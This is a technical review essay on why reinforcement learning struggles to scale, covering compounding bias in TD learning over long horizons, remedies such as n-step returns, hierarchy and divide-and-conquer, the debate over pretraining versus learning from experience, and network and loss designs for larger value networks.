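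The derivation also ignores discounting, which shrinks an inherited error by a factor of γ at each step. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* gives the resulting sum, which for a constant e cannot exceed e/(1 − γ), or 100e when γ is 0.99. But discounting also shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 4,096 steps away counts for about a billionth of a billionth of an immediate one. At γ = 0.999 it counts for 1.7%, but the error can then reach about 980e. Park thinks accumulating bias is the main reason practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999.

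Q-learning converges when the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. Each full sweep of exact backups then multiplies the largest error by at most γ (see *Notes*). A network shares its parameters across states, so correcting one value changes others, and the network usually can't represent the updated values exactly. A larger network fits them better but doesn't restore the convergence guarantee. In a small test in the *Notes*, a network with 257 parameters, enough to represent the correct values almost exactly, had larger and more erratic errors on a chain of 32 steps than on chains of 2 or 8, though the test used a single run at each length.

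Bootstrapping seems to scale when the targets don't form a chain. Park counts BYOL and DINO, two self-supervised methods that also learn from biased targets, among the objectives that scale, because their biases don't accumulate over a horizon.

### What the large successes used

Park begins with evidence he calls anecdotal. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, combined learning with a search through possible moves and did not use TD learning on board games. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a superhuman level, used PPO, an on-policy policy-gradient method. Developers who apply RL to language models mostly use PPO or its relatives. PPO has a value network, but on-policy methods can estimate values over many steps at once, with more noise. Park asks readers for examples of real-world success with one-step TD learning on the scale of AlphaGo or language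 models.

Another explanation is possible. As Park notes, all of these projects could easily generate fresh rollouts, so their developers had little reason to reuse old data. TD learning is most attractive where experience is hard to collect, as in robotics, but few people there have had enough data to find out how it scales. So we can't tell from this history whether one-step TD learning fails at scale or the big projects didn't need it.

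### The billion-transition study

The controlled evidence comes from Park, Frans and colleagues, who trained offline agents on four of the hardest simulated tasks in OGBench. A robot arm moves eight cubes into place in one task, and in two others it presses buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out on boards of 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid with 21 joints walks through a giant maze. The agent's only signal is whether it has reached the goal. Scripts generated the data by making the robots walk to random places, move random cubes and press random buttons. The datasets ranged from 1 million transitions, a standard size, to 1 billion.

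The team simplified everything except the decision-making. They gave agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might have required generalising beyond the data. They also checked that the same scripts gave good enough data on smaller versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, where the standard methods generally improved with more data.

They tested four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning imitates the actions in the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) and SAC+BC (SAC with a penalty for straying from the data) learn values by one-step TD. The fourth was contrastive RL. Even with a billion transitions, none solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the eight-cube task. SAC+BC reached 5% success in the maze and 19% and 11% on the puzzles. Goal-by-goal results in Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), *Transitive RL*, show that the 19% came from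 a single test goal on the 20-button board, which SAC+BC solved 95% of the time while never solving the other four.

Park, Frans and colleagues then tried nine fixes that do not shorten the horizon. They enlarged SAC+BC to as many as 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or even fell, and the eight-cube task remained unsolved. They also tried Transformers, more expressive policies, ten value networks instead of two, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), other learning rates, other update rates for the target network, larger batches and training for five times as long. Weight decay, larger batches and longer training all helped in the humanoid maze but did little for the other three tasks. This counts slightly against the theory, because the maze has the longest horizon, and ordinary fixes should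 help least there if the number of backups is the whole problem.

For a cleaner test, the team built a toy task called combination-lock, which has a row of H states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the beginning, and the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end. The team compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version for values of H from 256 to 4,096, using data that covered the whole task. The one-step version's performance dropped at a smaller H than the 64-step version's did.

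The team could compute the true values in this task, so they measured two errors. The TD error is the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target, while the Q error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger Q errors, which grew with distance from the end. So a developer who watches only the TD error, which training reduces, may not notice that the estimates are becoming very inaccurate.

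The lock also shows why such errors matter for behaviour. In the first state, the wrong action leaves the agent where it is, so the agent loses only one extra point out of a total of about 4,000. It has to estimate that small difference correctly in the state where the accumulated error is largest. An error that shifted both actions' estimated values equally would be harmless, but nothing in the training keeps the shifts equal.

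Enlarging the network, lowering the learning rate or slowing the target network gave little or no improvement on the lock. The team concedes that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still solve it. They claim only that one-step TD learning needs an impractical amount of compute and tuning as the horizon grows, not that it can't work at all.

### What shortening the horizon changed

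The first remedy used n-step returns in SAC+BC without changing its networks or the rest of its objective. This raised final success rates on many of the tasks, so it did more than speed up learning.

A second remedy shortens the policy's horizon. Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which action to take for every combination of state and distant goal, and in a maze the right action depends on the whole layout. A hierarchical policy uses one network to propose a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead and another to choose the actions that lead to it. Hierarchical imitation, which involves no value learning, did much better than ordinary imitation on some tasks, including the eight-cube task, where the flat methods had all scored zero.

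SHARSA, the team's own method, shortens both horizons. It works in three steps:

1. A network trained to imitate the data proposes several subgoals.
2. A value function trained with n-step returns scores them, and the agent takes the best.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, carries out the actions.

The value function learns by SARSA, so its target involves no maximum. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to score well above zero on all four tasks. They did not master all of them, and in some cases more data did not raise the score.

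These results are better evidence that several kinds of flat methods fail on long tasks than that accumulated bias is to blame. Imitation and contrastive RL also failed, and they don't bootstrap. With a billion transitions, contrastive RL reached 62% in the maze, with huge variation between runs, but only 1% and 0% on the puzzles. The evidence against bootstrapping in particular comes from the combination lock and the comparison between SAC+BC with and without n-step returns.

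How the agent picks actions from its values also matters a good deal. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Kwanyoung Park, Seohong Park and colleagues, 2025) reports 19% for n-step SAC+BC on the 20-button puzzle with 100 million transitions. Jeon and Lee list another n-step TD method at 92% with a billion. The two results differ in procedure as well as dataset size. Park, Oberai and colleagues found that, on the long puzzles, sampling several actions from an imitation policy and keeping the one with the highest value works better than adjusting the policy along the value function's gradient, as SAC+BC does. Some of what looks like a horizon effect on the puzzles may therefore come from how the agent picks actions.

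### Objections to the argument

n-step returns are popular in large RL systems because they are simple, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025), but they have a cost. Suppose a robot turns into the right corridor and then, in the recording, stumbles around for the next 63 steps. A 64-step return blames the good turn for the stumbling. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, describe this as valuing an action on the false assumption that the agent will go on behaving like whoever produced the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) makes a related complaint, that it becomes unclear which policy's value the agent is learning.

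The scripted data largely hide this drawback. The scripts choose random goals but carry out each motion competently, so short segments are nearly always good, and Park, Frans and colleagues list near-optimal short segments among their method's assumptions. The failure of one-step TD learning is more telling because it happened under such favourable conditions, but the success of n-step returns and SHARSA might not carry over to clumsier data, such as recordings of people or of half-trained robots.

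Action chunks avoid the false blame because the critic values a whole sequence of k actions, and the k recorded rewards belong to exactly that sequence. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) combines such a critic with a policy that sets subgoals. But long chunks require choosing many good actions at once, the same difficulty that Korniak and colleagues met with contrastive RL.

Abraham and colleagues' method, LQL, instead keeps the one-step target and adds a check against the recorded trajectory. The check relies on the fact that acting as well as possible from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the recording for a while and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the recorded rewards plus a later estimate exceed the current estimate, LQL pushes the current estimate up. If a later estimate implies that the recording beat the best action available earlier,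 LQL pushes the later estimate down. The check reuses numbers that TD learning has already computed. In the giant humanoid maze, LQL did well with stretches of 64 steps, while n-step TD learning got worse as n grew. This seems to contradict the other results in the same maze, but Abraham and colleagues test agents that also gather new experience. If LQL's results hold up at a billion transitions, they will suggest that one-step backups are fragile but can be repaired.

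It is also unclear whether H should count time steps or meaningful decisions. Kwanyoung Park and colleagues count 8 to 20 separate motions in the hardest goals of three of these tasks, spread over 700 to 3,000 time steps. By that count, the tasks involve far fewer than 100 meaningful decisions, yet one-step Q-learning still failed. The number of backups seems to matter more than the number of decisions, and a designer can reduce it by using longer time steps.

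Park, Frans and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work, including a paper with "escaping the curse of horizon" in its title, which suggests that the curse is not inevitable. That theory mainly concerns how much experience an agent needs when its states fit in a table, a setting where Q-learning also converges. It leaves open whether the curse can also be avoided with a neural network, which the team lists as a research question.

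### Divide and conquer

n-step returns and two-level hierarchies shorten the chain only by a constant factor. If the task becomes ten times longer, so does the chain. Park, Oberai and colleagues wanted a chain that grows much more slowly, and they found one for goal-reaching tasks. The shortest route from s to g is never longer than the shortest route that passes through some waypoint w:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

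If the agent receives a single reward of 1 on arrival and nothing in the environment is random, the best possible value is V = γ^d, and the inequality becomes

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

With γ = 0.99, a 50-step stretch has a value of 0.605, and multiplying the values of two such stretches gives 0.366, the value of the 100-step route. The agent can build the value of a long route from two shorter ones, and each of those the same way. In the best case, starting from single steps, a route of 4,096 steps takes 12 rounds of doubling.

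Finding the waypoint is difficult because an agent that searches all states for the best one may pick a state whose value it overrates. Transitive RL considers only waypoints on the recorded trajectory between s and g, and it replaces the strict maximum with a loss that favours higher estimates. With a billion transitions it scored 79% in the maze and 97% and 51% on the puzzles, about what n-step TD learning achieves when a researcher tunes n for each task. Seohong Park then presented the idea to a wider audience in *RL without TD learning* (2025), as an alternative to TD learning that scales well to long tasks. The scores are more modest than that description suggests. Not having to tune n is a real gain, but the shorter theoretical chain hadn't yet produced clearly better behaviour.

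Jeon and Lee think the order of learning was at fault. Transitive RL samples routes of all lengths at random, so it often estimates a long route from shorter ones whose estimates are still wrong. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly halves each recorded stretch until single steps remain, then trains from the shortest pieces up. It estimates each longer piece by multiplying the estimates for its two halves, without taking a maximum. For H = 4,096 and n = 64, their formulas give a chain of 63 bootstraps for n-step TD learning and 6 for DCRL. On the combination lock, DCRL's error stayed nearly flat as H grew from 256 to 2,048, while the errors of the other two methods climbed. In the maze, training the long pieces first cut success from 93% to 18%.

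The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Jeon and Lee report. Monte Carlo regression learns distances from the recorded trajectories without bootstrapping. The four-cube task used 100 million transitions, and the others used a billion.

| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | Monte Carlo | SHARSA | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
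| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 47 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| 24-button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 37 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 1 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

DCRL has the best average, 64 against SHARSA's 55, but its lead over Transitive RL in the maze is uncertain because Jeon and Lee report 79% for Transitive RL in this comparison and about 54% in another test on the same maze. DCRL still uses step-by-step bootstrapping. A recorded route may be a detour, so DCRL also uses n-step backups, with n chosen for each task, to join pieces of different trajectories. Without those backups, its average on ten standard tasks fell from 68% to 45%.

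The cube rows are the strongest evidence that horizon length isn't the only source of difficulty. The cube tasks take fewer steps than the maze, yet every flat method does badly on them and SHARSA beats DCRL by a wide margin. Jeon and Lee draw the same conclusion about the cubes, and they leave open when hierarchy helps.

Divide and conquer can also overestimate values when transitions are random. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent either next to its goal or to the far end of a corridor, with equal probability. The short trip takes 2 steps and the long one 11. With γ = 0.99 the true value is 0.938, but divide and conquer settles on 0.980, the value of the short trip, because it assumes the agent can repeat any recorded step at will. More data doesn't close the gap. Transitive RL also never updates its estimate for a state and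 a goal that no single trajectory connects.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose fixing this with one-step TD learning. Over a single step, its target correctly averages over the possible outcomes, and it needs no waypoint, so every pair of state and goal gets a target. Their method uses it to ground the short pieces and relies mostly on divide and conquer over longer distances. On tasks where the agent has to combine short trajectories, average success rose from 9.8% with Transitive RL to 35.2%. In the random teleporter mazes, it rose from 32.5% to 42.2%. These results come from standard benchmarks rather than the billion-transition tasks, so it is not yet known whether the one-step backups would cause trouble again on longer routes.

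### Learning a model of the environment

The essay also suggests avoiding long chains by having an agent learn a model of its environment from old data and then practise inside the model. Predicting the next state is ordinary supervised learning, which scales, and on-policy RL seems to scale too. Kwanyoung Park and colleagues built such an agent, called MAC.

Model errors also compound. A model that predicts one step ahead has to use its own predictions as inputs, and in the team's test on one of the puzzles its error diverged over 100 steps. MAC therefore predicts the result of ten actions at a time, so an imagined rollout of 100 steps takes only ten predictions. To keep the model close to its training data, MAC samples candidate action sequences from an imitation policy and chooses the one with the highest value.

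With 100 million transitions, MAC scored 30% on the eight cubes, against 19% for SHARSA, and 99% on the 20-button puzzle, against 91%. It used the same horizon settings on every task. In the giant humanoid maze it scored zero, as did every other model-based method in the comparison. The team attributes this to the physics of walking, where a foot touching the ground changes the motion abruptly and small prediction errors grow fast. n-step SAC+BC, which learns no model, reached 82% on the same maze with the same amount of data.

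## Two views on whether supervised pretraining must come first

Wang and colleagues and Park's group both trained randomly initialized networks entirely on the results of actions, either the agents' own or recorded ones. Many other researchers would start with supervised learning, which trains on examples that come with the right answer, and add RL only once the model is competent. Next-token prediction counts as supervised in this debate. Others expect human-made examples to run out and want developers to scale the experience that agents generate themselves.

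### The information argument

In his 2016 talk, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which needs no human labels, was the cake itself, supervised learning was the icing, and RL was the cherry. In *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, Peng (2019) calls the analogy one of the most popular memes in AI.

LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, also estimated that RL gives a machine a few bits of information for some samples, supervised learning gives 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting the next frames of a video gives millions. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In slides, LeCun (2019) gave the same estimates for RL and supervised learning but renamed unsupervised learning self-supervised learning.

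LeCun's millions of bits are raw bits, and many of them are useless. He himself called the video bits unreliable, and Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, cites measurements in which over 99% of the information in images was unpredictable pixel detail. The NeurIPS tutorial *Deep Unsupervised Learning* compares the information in images and labels for ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million images that each carry one of 1,000 labels. The labels hold about 12.8 million bits in total, while the images hold about 500 billion even at low resolution. If over 99% of those image bits are also unpredictable detail, under 5 billion useful bits remain, which could still be nearly 400 times what the labels hold.

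LeCun also concluded that "the more you ask of the machine, the larger it can be," and that predicting a value function does not ask enough. On this view, RL networks stayed small because they had so little to learn from.

The gap is easier to calculate for language models. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution and an automatic check marks it right or wrong. If the model passes with probability p, the mark carries on average

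H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half, and it falls to 0.08 when p is 1%. Ordinary text of the same length has 10,000 targets, and each carries −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, uses the prompt "The sky is". Pretraining immediately shows the model that the next word is "blue". With RL, the model would have to guess a word, find out that it was wrong and guess again, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to get through.

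Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a token of text carries at most 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 for most of it. At 3 bits each, 10,000 tokens of text carry around 30,000 bits, whereas an RL rollout of the same length yields one bit from its pass/fail mark. Ord assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models and about a million for long agent tasks. He concludes that RL yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

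Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less. Graders can also give partial credit, which raises the limit for RL, and much web text is of little use.

Zhao gives a recent version of LeCun's view, arguing that a failed test doesn't show the model where its program went wrong. Zhao grants that RL has made language models better at programming and mathematics, but says every successful system for code started from a strong pretrained model and relied on compilers, tests or similar checks.

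### The exploration argument

An RL agent also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. Suppose a task takes 20 choices with 10 options each, only one sequence is right, and the agent gets no feedback until the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second. A pretrained policy that is right 80% of the time on each choice succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about once in 87 attempts. That is often enough for RL to improve the policy, and gains in accuracy on each choice compound. At 90% per choice the policy succeeds about once in 8 attempts, and at 95% more than once in 3.

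Pretraining therefore increases the information that RL provides. When one attempt in 87 succeeds, each attempt yields about 0.09 bits on average, while the random agent's attempts yield almost none.

The figure of 10²⁰ assumes that the agent gets no feedback until the end. If it got feedback on each choice right away, 200 guesses would be enough. Many RL tasks fall between these two cases, so how much an agent needs pretraining depends on how often its environment gives useful feedback.

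Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, describes the cost of pretraining as an "exploration tax" that developers pay in advance. He points out that small models reason much better after training on solutions written by larger ones. They evidently have room for the skill, so he infers that they lacked a way of finding good solutions by themselves. He also cites a theoretical minimum for RL with no prior knowledge, in the simple case where a table can list every state and action. The number of episodes grows in proportion to

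S · A · H² / ε²

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon and ε the allowed gap from the best possible result. In a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a state and every token is an action, so Jiang considers RL from scratch practically impossible there.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study whether better exploration could replace a pretrained start, using a simplified class of language models. They measure how well a base model covers the good answers by the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives to an answer and the probability that the base model gives to it. For the 20-choice task, a policy that always succeeds has a ratio of about 87 to the pretrained policy and 10²⁰ to the random one. They show that the number of graded answers a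 learner needs doesn't have to depend on this ratio if it explores deliberately. In the worst case, though, the learner must still draw at least about that many samples from the model, so exploration can't remove the extra computation that a poor starting point requires.

### Experience as the resource to scale

David Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning in 1988, object that a corpus contains only what people have recorded, so it leaves out theorems and scientific discoveries not yet made. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that most of the human data that could improve a strong agent has already been used for training or soon will be. A fixed method for making synthetic data doesn't solve the problem, because a stronger agent soon outgrows it. The data an agent generates from its own experience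 improves as the agent does, and they expect it eventually to "dwarf the scale of human data".

Silver and Sutton make a similar point about rewards. If an expert scores an agent's proposal before anybody has tried it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards that measure consequences, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. They imagine an agent that learned to reason from the experts of a thousand years ago. It would explain physical problems in theistic terms until it could test its beliefs against the world.

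Wang and colleagues end their paper with the related question of where the data for large models will come from. They answer that RL agents collect their own data as they learn, whereas in supervised learning someone else has to assemble the dataset.

The best historical evidence for this view is AlphaZero. Its predecessor AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. It found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Silver and Sutton call its scalability with network size, experience and thinking time "potentially unlimited".

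Neither argument for pretraining applies to self-play. Patel notes that a player who faces an equal opponent wins about half the time, so each result provides close to one bit of information. Some games between two random players also produce a winner, so the learner has something to reinforce from the start. AlphaZero's network also learned from every move, because it was trained to match the moves that its search preferred. But most tasks have no opponent who improves at the same rate as the learner, and Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind never moved from simulators with exact rules to the open-ended real world.

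Silver and Sutton's more recent example is AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Both sides can cite it, since the human proofs came first but made up only about a thousandth of the total.

### The replies

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge objects that the information argument is based on the number of bits and not on what they are about. RL often improves a language model noticeably within ten training steps, which would be very odd if only the number of bits mattered. Training a model on its own successful rollouts as ordinary text, with a target at every token, provides far more bits than a pass/fail mark but works less well than RL. Millidge argues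 that most of those targets concern wording that has no effect on success, while the single bit from RL is about the result the developer wants. Patel similarly grants that RL's bits are few but very valuable.

Millidge, who calls his account speculative, thinks RL can move a model only a short way, so pretraining has to bring it close to a good solution first. He compares RL from scratch to filling a cave with a trickle of water, where a bigger cave doesn't help. This is nearly LeCun's point about network size, and Millidge uses it to explain why larger networks helped in language modelling but not in older RL.

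Another reply is that RL doesn't have to learn from the reward alone. Peng reports that the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel answered the cake picture with hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal, so the agent also learns from its failures. Contrastive RL uses the same idea. In a batch of 512, finding the goal that belongs to a given step gives up to log₂ 512, or 9 bits, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives up to 9,000 bits instead of one. If the amount of feedback limits the useful size of a network, contrastive agents should benefit more from larger networks than agents that learn from rewards. Wang and colleagues found that extra depth helped contrastive RL but not SAC, but SAC also bootstraps, so the comparison can't show that the amount of feedback made the difference.

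Zhao argues that unlimited experience wouldn't solve the problem, because quantity isn't the constraint. Agents in board games and simulators already have practically unlimited self-play data, yet RL has not scaled as smoothly as supervised learning on code. Zhao finds that RL has succeeded mostly where the reward is clear, the environment stays fixed or a program can check the result. AlphaZero fits that description. Zhao can therefore accept all of Silver and Sutton's claims about it and still doubt that the method will carry over to tasks where success is hard to define.

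Silver and Sutton's strongest reply is that pretraining may limit what an agent can eventually learn to do, even if it is the only practical way to start. Jiang, who defends pretraining as exploration done in advance, agrees that a model mostly samples the kinds of solutions that its pretraining made likely, and he thinks further progress will require exploring beyond them.

### How much pretraining is enough

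Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested the order of training. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies during pretraining. They then applied RL to each copy, rewarding correct final answers. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched the standard sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions before RL. Under Chinchilla's ratio, a model of this size would be pretrained on 20 billion tokens, so RL became useful well before pretraining was complete by that standard.

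Some runs that started RL early, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, failed to improve at all, and the 18% leaves those runs out. On harder competition problems, RL applied directly did worse than fine-tuning. To remedy this, Bansal and colleagues tried a model with 4 billion parameters, which started from higher scores but gained no more from RL, and 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text, which made the gain from RL much larger. The number of rollouts made no difference to the final result. These findings fit the exploration argument well, especially since the base model's chance of solving a problem in several attempts predicted how well it would do after RL.

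In the same experiment, when RL followed fine-tuning on a single worked solution per problem, the model became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a right answer in 32 attempts. When RL came straight after pretraining, both measures rose. Some of the narrowing that critics blame on human data may therefore come from the fine-tuning stage. Yet fine-tuning on about 23 worked solutions per problem beat RL at 32 attempts, so human examples still had the advantage where they were plentiful. These results come from small models and school or competition mathematics, and 4 billion tokens may not be enough for long agent tasks.

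Developers can also add a stage of practice without rewards between imitation and RL. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tested this by having agents act in an environment and learn from the results of their actions. On three benchmarks, RL after this stage reached higher final scores than RL after imitation alone. RL without a strong start scored lowest and trained unstably. The agents that practiced still started from a pretrained model.

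### What more compute should buy

Ord expects additional RL compute to make systems better at the tasks they are trained on without making them more broadly capable. RL can take a system past human level at a chosen task, while imitation tends to slow down near the top of the human range. But DeepMind's Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another, and its Go champion couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, so each larger model had abilities its developers didn't expect. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, he also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) cautions that there is little data on RL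 scaling.

Zhao expects more compute to bring steady gains on tasks where a program can check every output immediately, as with compilation or formal proofs. If the reward is vague or the agent can game it, more compute may make results worse, because the policy settles on a narrow set of outputs and stops trying alternatives. Zhao proposes testing this by comparing tasks, using the same type of model and the same amount of data, to see whether those with better feedback scale more predictably.

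Silver and Sutton predict that agents will keep improving as they gather more experience, across many fields and beyond human ability. In a simulator or a proof checker, more compute directly produces more experience. Elsewhere the agent has to wait for the results of its actions. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, whose trials take a long time however quickly an AI designs it. They count this delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement, but it also means that developers can't scale real-world experience just by buying more processors.

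## Whether the obstacle is the network or the training target

Developers can use extra compute for a larger network as well as for more experience, but for years a larger value network usually made an RL agent worse. One explanation researchers give is that the usual network designs became unstable or stopped learning as they grew, so better-designed layers should let value learning scale. The other is that the training target is the obstacle. A network that trains on its own estimates gains little from extra capacity because it only fits wrong targets more closely, so the algorithm has to change.

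### How larger value networks failed

The most visible failure was divergence, in which value estimates grow out of control. Bootstrapping makes this possible because an estimate that is too high raises the next target, which raises the next estimate. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, measured divergence on simulated dogs learning to stand, walk, trot and run. They used the same algorithm with three networks: a plain one, one with spectral normalisation (which limits how sharply the output can change with the input), and their own BroNet.

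| | BroNet | Spectral normalisation | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 763.5 | 73.5 | 167 |
| Average value estimate | 58 | 154 | 120,000 |
| TD error | 0.38 | 43,100 | 60 million |
| Size of gradient | 35.5 | 88 | 96,100 |

No agent can earn more than 1,000 points in an episode on these tasks, so an average estimate of 120,000 is far too high. The middle column shows that keeping the estimates from exploding isn't enough. Spectral normalisation kept them moderate, but the network still couldn't fit its targets, and the agent did worse than with the plain network.

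A network can also fail by gradually losing its ability to learn. This plasticity loss has several causes. One is that a growing share of units become dormant, meaning their average output is tiny compared with the rest of their layer. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) credits Sokar and colleagues with first reporting this in RL networks in 2023. Another cause is rank collapse, in which a layer's outputs shrink to combinations of a few patterns. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that common choices of architecture and optimiser speed this up.

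Normalisation layers, which most of the repairs use, can themselves cause learning to stall. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that doubling the weights that feed such a layer leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Weights tend to grow during training, so updates change the network less and less.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reviews work by Lyle and colleagues, who found that the number of dead units (those that output zero for every input) doesn't reliably track lost plasticity, meaning a reduced ability to keep learning. Sokar and Castro found that in image-based agents with networks four times the usual width, a large share of the dormant units sat in the layer that receives the flattened output of the image encoder. Norton's own experiments suggest that units die when a layer's inputs lie far from zero compared with how much they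 vary, because all the inputs then tend to fall on one side of a unit's on-off boundary. If they all fall on the off side, the unit gets no training signal and stays off.

### Repairs to the network

Many early fixes for plasticity loss reset part or all of the network during training and let it relearn from the replay buffer. This restores plasticity but takes extra compute, and an agent acting in the real world may briefly behave unsafely after a reset.

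BroNet instead stabilises the network itself, with layer normalisation after every fully connected layer and a residual connection around each pair of layers. Nauman and colleagues trained more than 15,000 agents and found that a critic with 26 million parameters and one update per environment step did much better than a small critic with 15 updates per step, and took a third of the time. The gains levelled off at about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size for SAC. Enlarging the actor didn't help and sometimes hurt.

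BroNet did poorly inside standard SAC, so this result does not clearly support the network explanation. BroNet also needed weight decay, resets and a bonus for trying promising actions. Nauman and colleagues changed the target too. SAC normally keeps two value estimates and uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. Using the average of the two instead was among the most important changes. A stable network seems to have made the guard unnecessary.

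Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, come closer to a test of the network alone, since they left SAC's algorithm as it was. On three humanoid tasks they enlarged both networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. The plain version got worse with size and the SimBa version kept improving. SimBa first rescales each input to a standard range. Each block then computes

x ← x + MLP(LayerNorm(x))

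where MLP is a small stack of fully connected layers, and the network normalises once more before its output. On hard humanoid and dog tasks, residual connections alone added 50 points to the average return and layer normalisation alone added 150, while all the components together added 550. Lee and colleagues credit a bias towards simple functions, because the designs that started out computing smoother functions also scaled better. That is a correlation across a handful of designs, so the explanation is less secure than the improvement.

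SimbaV2, which followed in 2025, also constrains the weights. As *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the network rescales its weight vectors to length 1 after each update:

W ← normalise(W − η · gradient)

Here η is the learning rate. The features passed between blocks also have length 1, and each block blends its result with its input in learned proportions. Fixing the length of the weights should prevent the slow stall described in *SingularClip*, since the weights can no longer grow. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards so that returns stay within a fixed range. *Momba* (2026), which reuses the design for agents with several objectives, keeps the limit on returns but drops a term that holds the variance of the rewards near 1, because the term brought no benefit.

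Obando-Ceron and colleagues found in 2024 that enlarging an ordinary image network hurt an agent's performance on Atari games. The agent did improve with more parameters when they used a mixture of experts, replacing the network's second-to-last layer with several parallel copies, called experts, and mixing their outputs. Researchers soon proposed a simpler alternative, which was to change the loss.

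### Training values by classification

Ordinary TD learning is regression, because it minimizes a squared loss on a single number. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) noticed that the large successes of supervised learning, including language models, used classification, and they treated value prediction as classification too.

They divide the range of possible values into bins with centres z₁, z₂ and so on. The network gives a probability to every bin, and its value estimate is the average of the centres, weighted by those probabilities. The target has to become a distribution too. The simplest exact way, called two-hot, splits the probability between the two centres on either side of the target y:

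weight on zᵢ = (zᵢ₊₁ − y) / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)

weight on zᵢ₊₁ = (y − zᵢ) / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)

With centres at whole numbers and a target of 2.3, bin 2 gets 0.7 and bin 3 gets 0.3, which average to 2.3. (Farebrother and colleagues print the two weights the other way round, which would give 2.7.) The better method, HL-Gauss, places a bell curve over the target and gives each bin the area above it. With their recommended spread of 0.75 bin widths, a target of 2.3 puts about 13% on bin 1, 46% on bin 2, 34% on bin 3 and 5% on bin 4. The average is still 2.3, but neighbouring bins share the credit, so the network learns that 2 is closer to 3 than to 9. The loss is then the cross-entropy of language modelling:

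loss = −Σ pᵢ log p̂ᵢ

where p is the target distribution and p̂ the network's.

On 20 Atari games, HL-Gauss with a single expert beat regression with any number of experts up to eight. Adding experts improved HL-Gauss further, and it stayed about 30% above regression throughout. When one agent learned 63 variants of Asteroids, regression got significantly worse as the networks grew towards 44 million parameters, while HL-Gauss improved slightly. Replacing regression with HL-Gauss in a 60-million-parameter Transformer for robot manipulation raised peak performance by 67%.

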